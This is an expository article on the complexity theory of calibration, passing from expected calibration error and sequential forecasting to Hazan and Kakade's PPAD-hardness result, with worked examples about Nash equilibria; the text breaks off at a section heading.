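# Is it computationally intractable to check whether an AI system's stated probabilities are calibrated?

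## What does it mean for stated probabilities to be calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses, a fraction p of the cases given that probability come true. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster states a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. The idea comes from the literature on forecasting, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to any system that attaches probabilities to its outputs, including language models, which can answer a question and add a remark such as "I am 80% sure".

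People and programs act on stated probabilities, so an auditor (whoever checks those probabilities against outcomes) has reason to test them. Developers seldom publish the results of such tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the omission to convention, since most benchmarks already supply the necessary data. An earlier theorem suggests that computational difficulty could also be an obstacle. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, proved that an efficient algorithm for producing finely calibrated forecasts, whatever the outcomes, would also compute approximate Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in a game from which neither player can gain more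 than a little by deviating. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do that. Whether the auditor's job is also hard depends on several distinctions that the word "calibration" tends to hide.

### Frequencies, gaps and the expected calibration error

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the standard definition for events that either happen (y = 1) or do not (y = 0). A predictor p assigns each case x a number p(x) between 0 and 1. It is perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v it uses. This means that among all the cases given the forecast v, the event happens in a fraction v of them.

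Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a single dry day cannot show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong. Two calibrated forecasters can also give different probabilities for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Gopalan and Hu point out that these forecasts don't contradict each other, because each forecaster's frequencies average over a different set of days.

A user can take calibrated probabilities at face value. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. If they had only a calibrated forecast, they would do best by applying the same rule to the forecast.

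Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated, even though those probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Most forecasters miss perfect calibration, and an auditor wants to know by how much. Imagine a language model that answers 200 questions and attaches one of three probabilities to each answer:

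| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 15 points |

The model is underconfident when it states 60% and overconfident when it states 95%. Its "95%" answers are in fact no more reliable than its "80%" answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by how often the model states each probability:

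ECE = (50/200) × 0.10 + (50/200) × 0 + (100/200) × 0.15 = 0.025 + 0 + 0.075 = 0.10.

On average, the stated probability is 10 points away from the frequency. This average uses the absolute size of each gap, so underconfidence in one row doesn't cancel overconfidence in another. A cruder comparison, between the model's average stated probability (82.5%) and its overall share of right answers (77.5%), would give a difference of only 5 points.

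Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the calculation needs only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was right. It also needs several answers at each stated probability. If a model states 0.8137 only once, the observed frequency for that probability can only be 0 or 1. Auditors therefore usually sort the forecasts into bins, say from 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the fraction of answers that were right, though the result depends on where the bins begin and end. Theorists have proposed measures that avoid bins, such as the smooth calibration error, which weights forecasts by functions that vary slowly, and the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated.

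### One answer or a whole distribution

The table records a yes-or-no forecast of whether the model's answer is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) formalises this setup. The model receives a question, writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, and then states a number c, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Even if the question has thousands of possible answers, the event being forecast has only two outcomes, right and wrong.

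A forecaster can also give a probability to each of d possible outcomes. The whole distribution is calibrated if, among all the cases with the same list of d probabilities, the outcomes occur in those proportions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of sun, 30% of rain and 10% of snow every day for 100 days, and there are 60 days of sun, 10 of rain and 30 of snow. An auditor who checks only the most likely outcome, sun, finds no error, but the forecasts for rain and snow are each off by 20 percentage points.

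Class-wise calibration falls between these two standards. It treats each outcome as a separate yes-or-no event and would catch the error about rain. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, ranks calibration of the top answer as the weakest notion, class-wise calibration as stronger, and joint calibration of all the outcomes as the strongest.

The strongest notion requires comparing many more groups. If a forecaster rounds every probability to a multiple of 10%, a yes-or-no event allows 11 different forecasts. Three outcomes allow 66, ten allow 92,378, and twenty allow about 20 million. The number of outcomes, d, is important to the 2012 theorem because Hazan and Kakade measure an algorithm's running time partly by how it grows with d.

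### Sequences and samples

Theorists study calibration in two settings, which differ in where the outcomes come from.

In the sequential setting, the forecaster makes its forecasts one after another, and nothing is assumed about the outcomes. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) describes this as a game of T rounds between a forecaster and an adversary. In each round, the forecaster picks a probability while the adversary picks the outcome, and then each sees the other's choice. Both may randomise and use everything that happened in earlier rounds. The adversary is included so that any guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one that reacts to the forecasts. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) also let the adversary know how likely the forecaster is to choose each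 number, but not which number it then draws. The complete record of forecasts and outcomes is called the transcript.

The sampling setting assumes that all cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This fits an ordinary audit, in which the auditor freezes the model, draws questions from some source, and records each stated probability and whether the model's answer was right. The model's performance on one question doesn't affect which questions come later or what their correct answers are.

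Calibration is provably harder to achieve when an adversary chooses the outcomes than when they are sampled from a fixed distribution. Huang and colleagues compare the two settings by adding up the gaps over T rounds instead of averaging them. Simple algorithms keep this total from growing faster than about √T when the distribution is fixed, but no forecaster can guarantee growth slower than about T^0.543 against an adversary.

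### Producing, repairing and checking

"Calibration" also refers to three different tasks. In metrology, the science of measurement, it strictly means only comparing an instrument with a standard, and adjusting the instrument afterwards is a separate step. Writers on machine learning use the word more loosely.

Producing calibrated forecasts means stating probabilities before the outcomes are known and having them turn out to be calibrated. The difficulty depends on the setting. Gopalan and Hu note that the task has trivial solutions when the distribution is fixed, because a forecaster can state the overall frequency of the event every time. In the sequential setting, that frequency may drift or an adversary may steer it, so the forecaster needs a nontrivial strategy.

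Repair starts with an existing, miscalibrated predictor. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reserves the term "model calibration" for this process, in which an engineer adjusts a few parameters on a set of labelled examples until the model's confidence better matches its measured success. For the model in the table, a crude repair would replace every "95%" with 80% and every "60%" with 70%. Replacing every number with the overall 77.5% would also remove the miscalibration, but it would remove everything useful in the forecasts too. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, rule out such repairs by requiring that a repair not increase the predictions' squared error.

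*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) defines the task of checking calibration for yes-or-no events in the sampling setting. The tester receives a tolerance ε and n independent pairs, each a prediction with its outcome. With probability at least 2/3, it must return "yes" if the source of the pairs is perfectly calibrated and "no" if the source is at a distance of at least ε from calibration. (Running the tester several times on fresh data and taking the majority result makes it as reliable as one likes.) If the source is miscalibrated by less than ε, either result is acceptable. The paper allows this margin because no finite sample can distinguish perfect calibration from an arbitrarily small departure.

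### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of its input size in steps, such as the square or the cube. Theorists treat this as the rough boundary of what is feasible to compute. For an input of size 100, a cubic algorithm takes a million steps, while one that takes 2^100 steps would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. For a calibration algorithm, Hazan and Kakade count the total computing time over all rounds and ask whether it is polynomial in d and in 1/ε, where ε is the precision of the forecasts.

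Hardness results usually concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Typical instances may still be easy, and an algorithm that fails on a few contrived inputs may work well in practice.

Theorists mostly use reductions to show that problems are hard. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns any solver for B into a solver for A. If the procedure is efficient, then an efficient solver for B would give an efficient solver for A, so B is at least as hard as A. The reduction doesn't show whether B is much harder than A.

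NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms each. A satisfying assignment may take a long time to find, but a computer can check it quickly. coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" has such a proof. It includes the question of whether a formula is false under every assignment, because a single satisfying assignment proves the answer is "no". A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because it is a claim about all the assignments.

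3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it, but nobody has proved that it lacks a polynomial-time algorithm. Whether it has one is the P versus NP question. According to 新智元's Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), that question was still open in late November 2026, after AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

For this reason, most hardness results are conditional. They show that if A has no efficient algorithm, then neither does B, so they are only as convincing as the assumption about A. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives two reasons for believing that P and NP differ. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability without success, and such an algorithm would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Gasarch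 finds the second reason more persuasive.

Assumptions of this kind can fail. Gasarch had drafted those reasons two years earlier, alongside a defence of three other hardness assumptions, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted all three. One was the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, cautions in its post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the results derived from that hypothesis need not be false. The refutation removes one argument for them, and the problems they describe may or may not turn out to be hard.

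An auditor with unlimited computing power may still have too little data to check calibration. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 answers, and 75 of them are right. A perfectly calibrated model would get 75 or fewer right about one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence of miscalibration. More labelled answers would help, but a faster computer would not. The number of labelled cases needed to answer a question, however much computation is available, is called its sample complexity. In 3-SAT, by contrast, the formula contains all the information needed, and the difficulty is entirely in the search. Gopalan and colleagues find both obstacles in forecasts over many outcomes. Some definitions of calibration require a number of labelled cases that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Another requires only a modest number of cases but, under a standard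 assumption, an infeasible amount of computation.

### The inference from producing to auditing

The worry that begins with Hazan and Kakade's theorem can now take the form of an argument:

1. Producing calibrated forecasts is PPAD-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class whose hardest members include computing Nash equilibria.
2. So checking whether forecasts are calibrated is intractable.
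3. So an audit cannot certify that an AI system's stated probabilities are calibrated.

Statement 1 is a shortened version of the theorem, which covers sequential forecasts over d outcomes and algorithms that must succeed against every sequence. The theorem implies intractability only if randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in PPAD. Statement 2 is about checking forecasts, and it follows from statement 1 only if checking them is at least as hard as producing them. Statement 3 is about an auditor who has a fixed model and a sample of its answers, most often marked right or wrong. It follows from statement 2 only if the check described there as intractable is the one this auditor has to perform.

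## How can a forecaster be calibrated against any sequence?

The modern theory of sequential calibration grew out of a 1982 theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid about coherent Bayesian forecasters. Such a forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, and updates it by the rules of probability as each day's weather comes in. Dawid proved that the prior assigns probability 1 to the forecaster being calibrated in the long run. But if the prior describes the weather badly, the forecasts can be badly miscalibrated, and the forecaster cannot correct for past errors without giving up coherence. Only a prior whose forecasts were calibrated on every sequence would avoid this conflict, and Dawid thought it "doubtful although not impossible" that one existed.

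*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every sequence. Oakes lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast. After a forecast of x, it rains with probability x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − x if x is larger. A forecast of 20% is followed by a 70% chance of rain, and a forecast of 80% by a 20% chance. No forecast equals the chance of rain that follows it, so if the forecaster keeps using a number, the frequency of rain after that forecast settles at a different value.

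### An adversary that defeats every deterministic forecaster

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, mention an even simpler adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose the forecaster is deterministic, so past forecasts and weather determine the next forecast. Suppose also that the auditor uses strong calibration, which puts each forecast wholly into one cell. Days with a forecast of 49% go into one cell, and days with a forecast of 50% go into another.

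In every cell below 50%, all the days are wet, so the observed frequency is 100% and the gap is more than 50 points. In every cell at 50% or above, all the days are dry, so the observed frequency is 0% and the gap is at least 50 points. The expected calibration error is therefore at least 0.5, however long the sequence and whatever the forecaster does.

More computing power would not help the forecaster, because the adversary can run the same deterministic procedure and choose the whole sequence of weather before the first day. Wider cells hardly help either. If the auditor pools all forecasts from 45% to 55%, the adversary can keep every day in that cell dry, which leaves a gap of at least 45 points between the average forecast and the actual frequency of rain.

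### Randomising the forecast

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra overcame this obstacle in 1998. Their forecaster assigns a probability to each possible forecast and draws one at random, and the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the draw. Foster and Vohra proved that, for any tolerance ε, some strategy of this kind keeps the expected calibration error at or below ε in the long run against every adversary.

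One proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For yes-or-no events, the version by Foster and Hart goes as follows:

1. The forecaster restricts itself to a grid of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%. For each grid point c it records the past error e(c), which is the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, minus c.
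2. The next day becomes a small game. The forecaster picks a grid point c and the adversary picks the weather a, with a = 1 for rain and a = 0 for a dry day. The adversary's payoff is e(c) × (a − c), the past error times the new one. It is positive when the new error has the same sign as the past error and so reinforces it.
3. If the adversary had to announce a chance of rain first, the forecaster could state the nearest grid point. On this grid, the expected new error would be at most 5 points, so the expected payoff would be close to zero.
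4. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do as well by moving first, provided that it may randomise. So there is a distribution over the grid points that keeps the expected payoff close to zero whether it rains or not.
5. The forecaster finds such a distribution every day and draws from it. New errors then hardly reinforce old ones on average, and the long-run calibration error is at most about the distance from any probability to the nearest grid point.

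For yes-or-no events, the forecaster doesn't have to solve the game. The past error at 0% cannot be negative, because it cannot rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the past error at 100% cannot be positive. If some grid point has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster states that probability. Otherwise, the error must change from positive to negative between two neighbouring points, and Foster and Hart's forecaster randomises between those two.

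Suppose it has rained on 50% of the days with a forecast of 40% (an error of +0.10) and on 45% of the days with a forecast of 50% (an error of −0.05). The forecaster states 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, which makes the average past error zero. The adversary's expected payoff is then:

- if it rains: 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.60 − 2/3 × 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.003
- if it stays dry: −1/3 × 0.10 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.003

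Neither choice of weather helps the adversary. With a grid of tenths, the procedure guarantees a long-run calibration error of at most 5 percentage points, and a finer grid lowers that limit. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the procedure corrects for past errors without needing to know tomorrow's weather.

### Scoring with continuous weights

The forecaster can also stay deterministic if the auditor changes the score to group nearby forecasts together. For example, a forecaster might alternate between 49.9% and 50% while the adversary makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, so it rains every second day. Strong calibration scores the two forecasts separately and gives an error of about 0.5. If the auditor treats them as the same forecast, they are almost perfectly calibrated.

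In 2004, Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, introduced a score that treats such forecasts alike. It uses weight functions w, which give each forecast f a weight w(f) between 0 and 1 and change only gradually as f changes. The error for a given w over T rounds is

(1/T) × the sum over all rounds of w(forecast) × (outcome − forecast).

A forecaster is weakly calibrated if this error tends to zero for every such w and every sequence of outcomes. In the example, the wet days contribute errors of +0.501 and the dry days errors of −0.500. The two forecasts have almost the same weight, so the errors nearly cancel, and the average is below 0.001 if the weight changes no faster than the forecast. Strong calibration corresponds to weights that jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of a cell, and the adversary wins by exploiting that jump.

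Kakade and Foster proved that some deterministic forecaster is weakly calibrated on every sequence. Their algorithm, Forecast the Fixed Point, handles any number d of outcomes. The possible forecasts form a region (a triangle when d = 3), which the algorithm divides into small cells. Any forecast inside a cell is a weighted average of the cell's corners. After each round, the algorithm uses those weights to divide the forecast's error among the corners of its cell, and it keeps a running average error μ(v) for each corner v.

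To choose the next forecast, the algorithm uses a map that moves each corner v to v + μ(v), in the direction of its past error. The map moves each point between the corners by the corresponding weighted average of their errors. It is continuous, and Kakade and Foster enlarge the region slightly so that no point is sent outside it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the map leaves at least one point unmoved. The algorithm outputs such a point as its forecast, and the weighted average of the corners' past errors there is zero.

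This choice keeps the errors from building up, as measured by the sum of the squared lengths of the corners' total errors. Because the past errors balance at the forecast, each new round adds at most 9 to this sum, whatever the outcome, so the sum is at most 9T after T rounds. Averaging divides each total error by T and therefore the sum of squares by T², which leaves at most 9/T, and this tends to zero. Kakade and Foster then extend the result to every gradually changing weight function by approximating each function with the corner weights and slowly shrinking the cells.

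For yes-or-no events, the fixed point is where the error curve crosses zero. If the errors at 40% and 50% are +0.10 and −0.05, a straight line between them crosses zero at about 46.7%, and a deterministic forecaster would state that number. Rounding it to 40% with probability 1/3 and to 50% with probability 2/3 reproduces the randomised recipe. Kakade and Foster use the same kind of rounding, for any number of outcomes, to turn weakly calibrated forecasts into strongly calibrated ones, to within an error determined by the size of the cells.

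A deterministic forecaster of this kind can publish each forecast before the adversary chooses the outcome and still be weakly calibrated, whereas a randomised forecaster has to keep its draw hidden until then. Foster and Hart show that being able to publish forecasts in advance lets players who respond to a shared forecast end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Hazan and Kakade's hardness theorem uses this link between weak calibration and Nash equilibrium.

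### Polynomial in which quantities?

Foster and Hart divide calibration procedures according to the mathematical tool that finds each forecast:

| | Minimax procedures | Fixed-point procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Random | Deterministic |
| Guarantee | Strong calibration, up to ε | Weak calibration |
| Calculation in each round | A linear programme | A fixed point of a continuous map |

A forecaster that randomises only among neighbouring grid points can achieve strong calibration up to ε, but when there are many outcomes, Foster and Hart's method needs a fixed point to find those grid points.

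They describe the division as one between polynomial and non-polynomial computation. Minimax problems have polynomial-time algorithms, while calibration by fixed points falls "essentially" in PPAD, whose hardest problems probably have no such algorithms. They rely on Hazan and Kakade for the claim about calibration and PPAD.

A computer can solve a linear programme in time polynomial in the programme's size, but this programme, written out in full, has a variable for every grid point. A grid of precision ε for d outcomes has (1/ε)^O(d) points, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026, *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*). So the minimax calculation, done this way, takes time polynomial in 1/ε when d is fixed, but exponential in d.

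When d is fixed, a computer can also find a fixed point in time polynomial in 1/ε. It goes through the cells one by one, solving a small system of linear equations and inequalities in each, until it finds a cell that contains a fixed point. The difference between the two kinds of procedure therefore matters for complexity theory only when the running time must also be polynomial in d, as Hazan and Kakade require.

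### How many rounds does calibration take?

However fast a forecaster computes, it also needs enough rounds for its errors to average out. For yes-or-no events, that number is modest. Foster and Vohra's method brings the average error down to ε within about 1/ε³ rounds, or about 8,000 days of daily forecasts for an error of 5 percentage points. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) reports the best current bounds, which put the minimum number of rounds needed between roughly 1/ε^2.2 and 1/ε³.

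With d outcomes, the older methods need (1/ε)^Θ(d) rounds, where Θ(d) means proportional to d, because they work with the whole grid. Peng gave the first method whose number of rounds is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. It needs d^Õ(1/ε²) rounds, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

Peng's method keeps about log(d)/ε² sub-forecasters. Each one's forecast is the frequency of each outcome so far in its current time window. The windows range from the entire sequence down to short stretches. In each round, the method picks one sub-forecaster at random and uses its forecast.

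The proof relies on entropy, a measure of how varied a set of outcomes is. If the frequencies in a long window predict the next stretch badly, the mix of outcomes must differ between parts of the window. The parts are then less varied, on average, than the whole, and a sub-forecaster with shorter windows can use this. Entropy starts no higher than log d and cannot fall below zero, so only a small share of the sub-forecasters can do badly. Each round takes about d log(1/ε) steps. For a fixed ε, both the number of rounds and the total computing time are therefore polynomial in d, even though the method achieves strong calibration of the whole distribution.

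Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2026, *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*) obtained the same bound with a nearly identical algorithm and a more general proof. In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri reduced the bound to d^O(1/ε). Their algorithm averages past outcomes with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, from newest to oldest, then picks one of its stored averages at random using the same weights.

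The following table compares these rates of growth for ε = 0.1. It sets all the hidden constants to 1 and ignores logarithmic factors, so the numbers aren't estimates of actual running times.

| Outcomes, d | Grid methods, (1/ε)^d | Peng's bound, d^(1/ε²) | Fishelson and Mohri's bound, d^(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^100 | 10^10 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^200 | 10^20 |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | 10^300 | 10^30 |

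On these figures, Peng's bound improves on the grid methods only when there are several hundred outcomes. Even the newest bound requires far more forecasts than any real sequence contains. "Polynomial in d" describes how a bound grows with the number of outcomes when the precision is fixed, and the exponent can still be enormous.

### Lower bounds without a complexity assumption

Peng proved that every forecaster needs at least d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)) rounds, so the exponent must grow at least about as fast as log(1/ε). If ε is fixed, this lower bound is polynomial in d. If ε shrinks as d grows, for example as 1/d, the exponent keeps growing and the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in d.

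Peng's proof uses a sequence of outcomes whose probabilities keep changing. The proof works even if the forecaster learns the true probabilities at the start of each round. If the forecaster states those probabilities, it makes so many different forecasts that each cell contains too few rounds for the observed frequencies to come close to the forecast. If it reuses earlier forecasts to put more rounds in each cell, it must have assigned those probabilities before knowing which outcomes would occur later, and most of those guesses turn out wrong.

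Fishelson and colleagues strengthened this result by proving that an average error below ε takes more than exp(c × min{d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}) rounds, for some small constant c. When d is large compared with 1/ε, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. Their proof uses swap regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another. A player who responds optimally to calibrated forecasts has low swap regret. Earlier work had constructed sequences that force high swap regret for this many rounds, so no forecaster can become calibrated sooner.

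Neither lower bound depends on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP or the hardness of PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for Nash equilibria would not weaken them. Both are stated in terms of the number of rounds and hold even if the forecaster has unlimited computation in each round. They also hold for randomised forecasters, even when the adversary fixes its method for generating the outcomes in advance and does not react to the forecasts.

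These bounds apply to strong calibration of the whole distribution. They don't apply to yes-or-no forecasts, for which about 1/ε³ rounds are enough, and neither proof covers weak calibration. Hazan and Kakade's theorem doesn't follow from these bounds, because it concerns weak calibration and computing time.

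## What exactly was proved PPAD-hard?

Hazan and Kakade's proof uses a weakly calibrated forecaster to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The harder such equilibria are to find, the harder this kind of forecasting must be. Computer scientists describe the difficulty of finding them with the class PPAD.

### Finding the other end of a line

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD ("polynomial parity argument on a directed graph") in 1991. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) defines it through a single problem, End of the Line.

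Each point in a huge collection has a label of m zeros and ones. Arrows run between some of the points, and each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The arrows therefore form separate lines and loops, with some isolated points left over. A line starts at the point whose label is all zeros. The task is to find another point where a line starts or ends.

With m = 300, this graph has about 2 × 10^90 points, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write it out. The input is instead two small circuits. The successor circuit S takes a point's label and returns the label of the next point, and the predecessor circuit P returns the label of the previous one. An arrow runs from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x.

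A solution always exists. A path that follows the arrows from the all-zeros point cannot return to a point it has already visited, because that point would then have one incoming arrow too many. Since there are finitely many points, the path must stop, and the point where it stops is a solution.

Checking a proposed solution x is quick. The first test runs S on x and then P on the result. If the final output isn't x, no arrow leaves x, and x is a valid answer. The second test runs P first and then S, to check whether an arrow enters x. Each test takes two circuit evaluations, however many points the graph has.

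Finding a solution seems much harder. The circuits give only a point's immediate neighbours, and the line from the all-zeros point may pass through a large share of the 2^m points before it stops. Goldberg notes that following the line and checking the points one by one both take exponential time in the worst case.

PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to End of the Line. A reduction from search problem A to search problem B uses two fast procedures. One turns an instance of A into an instance of B, and the other turns any solution of that B instance into a solution of the original A instance. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and End of the Line also reduces to it. As with End of the Line, a computer can check a proposed solution to any PPAD problem in polynomial time, and every instance has a solution, whereas a 3-SAT formula may have no satisfying assignment.

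Fixed points lead to lines of this kind. If a continuous map sends a triangle into itself, we can divide the triangle into many small ones and colour each of their corners red, yellow or black, according to which corner of the large triangle the map moves it away from. By Sperner's lemma, some small triangle has corners of all three colours. The map moves this triangle's corners in conflicting directions, so if the small triangles are small enough, the map hardly moves the points there.

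You can find such a triangle by entering from outside across an edge with one red end and one yellow end, then continuing to cross edges of that kind. A small triangle without all three colours has either two red-yellow edges or none, so a walk that enters through one can leave through the other. The walk can therefore stop only at a triangle with all three colours. The small triangles correspond to the points in End of the Line, and the crossings to the arrows.

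In one dimension there are only two colours, and binary search quickly finds the place where they change. The yes-or-no forecaster's search for a sign change in its past errors is a search of this kind. Goldberg points out that binary search no longer works in two dimensions.

### Approximate equilibria and how to check them

In a two-player game with k actions per player, every pair of actions gives each player a payoff, here between 0 and 1. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. Two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. They form an η-approximate equilibrium if neither can raise it by more than η. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, and his proof used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

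In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The Matcher gets 1 if the coins agree, and the Mismatcher gets 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Suppose the Matcher shows heads 55% of the time and the Mismatcher 50%. Both expect a payoff of 0.5, but the Mismatcher could get 0.55 by always showing tails. The pair is therefore a 0.05-approximate equilibrium.

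Checking a proposed equilibrium is as easy as checking the end of a line. For each player, we compute the expected payoff of each of the k actions against the other player's strategy, then compare the highest with the payoff of the player's own strategy. A mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs, so no mixed strategy can beat the best single action. The check takes about 2k² multiplications, or two million when each player has a thousand actions.

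Matching pennies is also easy to solve, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and linear programming finds an equilibrium of any such game in polynomial time. But for general two-player games, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding a k^(−c)-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant c > 0. For k = 100 and c = 1, the tolerance is 0.01. In their construction, the probabilities in the mixed strategies represent numbers and logical values, and the equilibrium conditions force those probabilities to carry out a computation. Any equilibrium then encodes a solution to a fixed-point problem.

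So no algorithm finds η-approximate equilibria in time polynomial in both k and 1/η unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Hazan and Kakade use the version for randomised algorithms. If one could find these equilibria in that time, PPAD would be contained in RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time.

The result applies only when the tolerance shrinks as the game grows. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta that, for a fixed tolerance, takes k^O(log k/η²) steps, which is far fewer than exponential but more than polynomial.

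### Using a forecaster to solve a game

Kakade and Foster linked weak calibration to equilibria through a process in which all players respond to a shared forecast of what everyone will do. The time this process takes to get close to an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players and actions, and nobody knew then whether a fast way to compute equilibria existed. After Chen, Deng and Teng's work made a fast method look unlikely, Hazan and Kakade used the same link to argue that fast calibration is unlikely too.

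Their algorithm takes a two-player game and a deterministic, weakly calibrated forecaster. It simulates both players for T rounds:

1. The forecaster predicts what the two players will do. The outcomes are the pairs of actions, so there are d = k² of them, and the forecaster gives each a probability. Adding up the right pairs gives a forecast for each player separately.
2. Each player responds to the forecast of the other player's action, choosing an action that is best or nearly best against it.
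3. The algorithm draws the two actions independently from these responses. The resulting pair is the outcome of the round, and the forecaster sees it before making its next forecast.
4. After the last round, the algorithm picks one of the T forecasts at random and rounds it to a corner of its cell, using the corner weights that define weak calibration. It returns the two players' responses to that corner as its approximate equilibrium.

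The responses in step 2 need smoothing. In matching pennies, the Matcher's best response to a 49.9% forecast of heads is tails, and to a 50.1% forecast it is heads. Weak calibration treats these two forecasts as almost the same, so it would average outcomes from opposite responses. To prevent this, Hazan and Kakade shift each probability in the forecast by a random amount of at most δ, move the result to the nearest valid distribution, and let the player respond to that. The smoothed response is the average of the best responses over all such shifts. To draw an action from it, the algorithm needs only one random shift and one ordinary best response.

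With δ = 0.1, the Matcher shows heads with probability 50% when the forecast for the Mismatcher is 50% heads, 87.5% when it is 55%, and 100% when it is 60%.

### Forecasts that contradict themselves

Matching pennies shows why most forecasts fail in this process. Suppose the forecaster predicts that each player will independently show heads with probability 80%. In response, the Matcher always shows heads and the Mismatcher always shows tails, a pair to which the forecast gave a probability of only 16%. If the forecaster repeats this forecast, the gaps between forecast and frequency, added over the four possible pairs, total 1.68 out of a possible 2.

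The next table gives the smoothed responses to several forecasts, again with δ = 0.1. Each number is a probability of heads.

| Forecast for Matcher | Forecast for Mismatcher | Matcher's response | Mismatcher's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 52% | 52% | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the forecast in the last row matches the behaviour that it causes. Copying the most recent outcome doesn't help the forecaster. If it predicts with certainty that the Matcher will show heads and the Mismatcher tails, both show tails. If it then predicts two tails, the Mismatcher switches to heads. If it next predicts tails for the Matcher and heads for the Mismatcher, both show heads. If it predicts two heads, the Matcher shows heads and the Mismatcher tails, which was the first forecast. The forecaster repeats this cycle forever and is wrong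 every time.

The forecaster also has to predict correctly how the players' outcomes occur together. Suppose it predicts two heads with probability 50% and two tails with probability 50%. This forecast gives each player a 50% chance of heads, so both respond by tossing a fair coin. But they toss independently, so each of the four pairs comes up 25% of the time. The only forecast that matches the players' behavior is 25% for every pair, which is the equilibrium of the game.

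### From calibration error to equilibrium error

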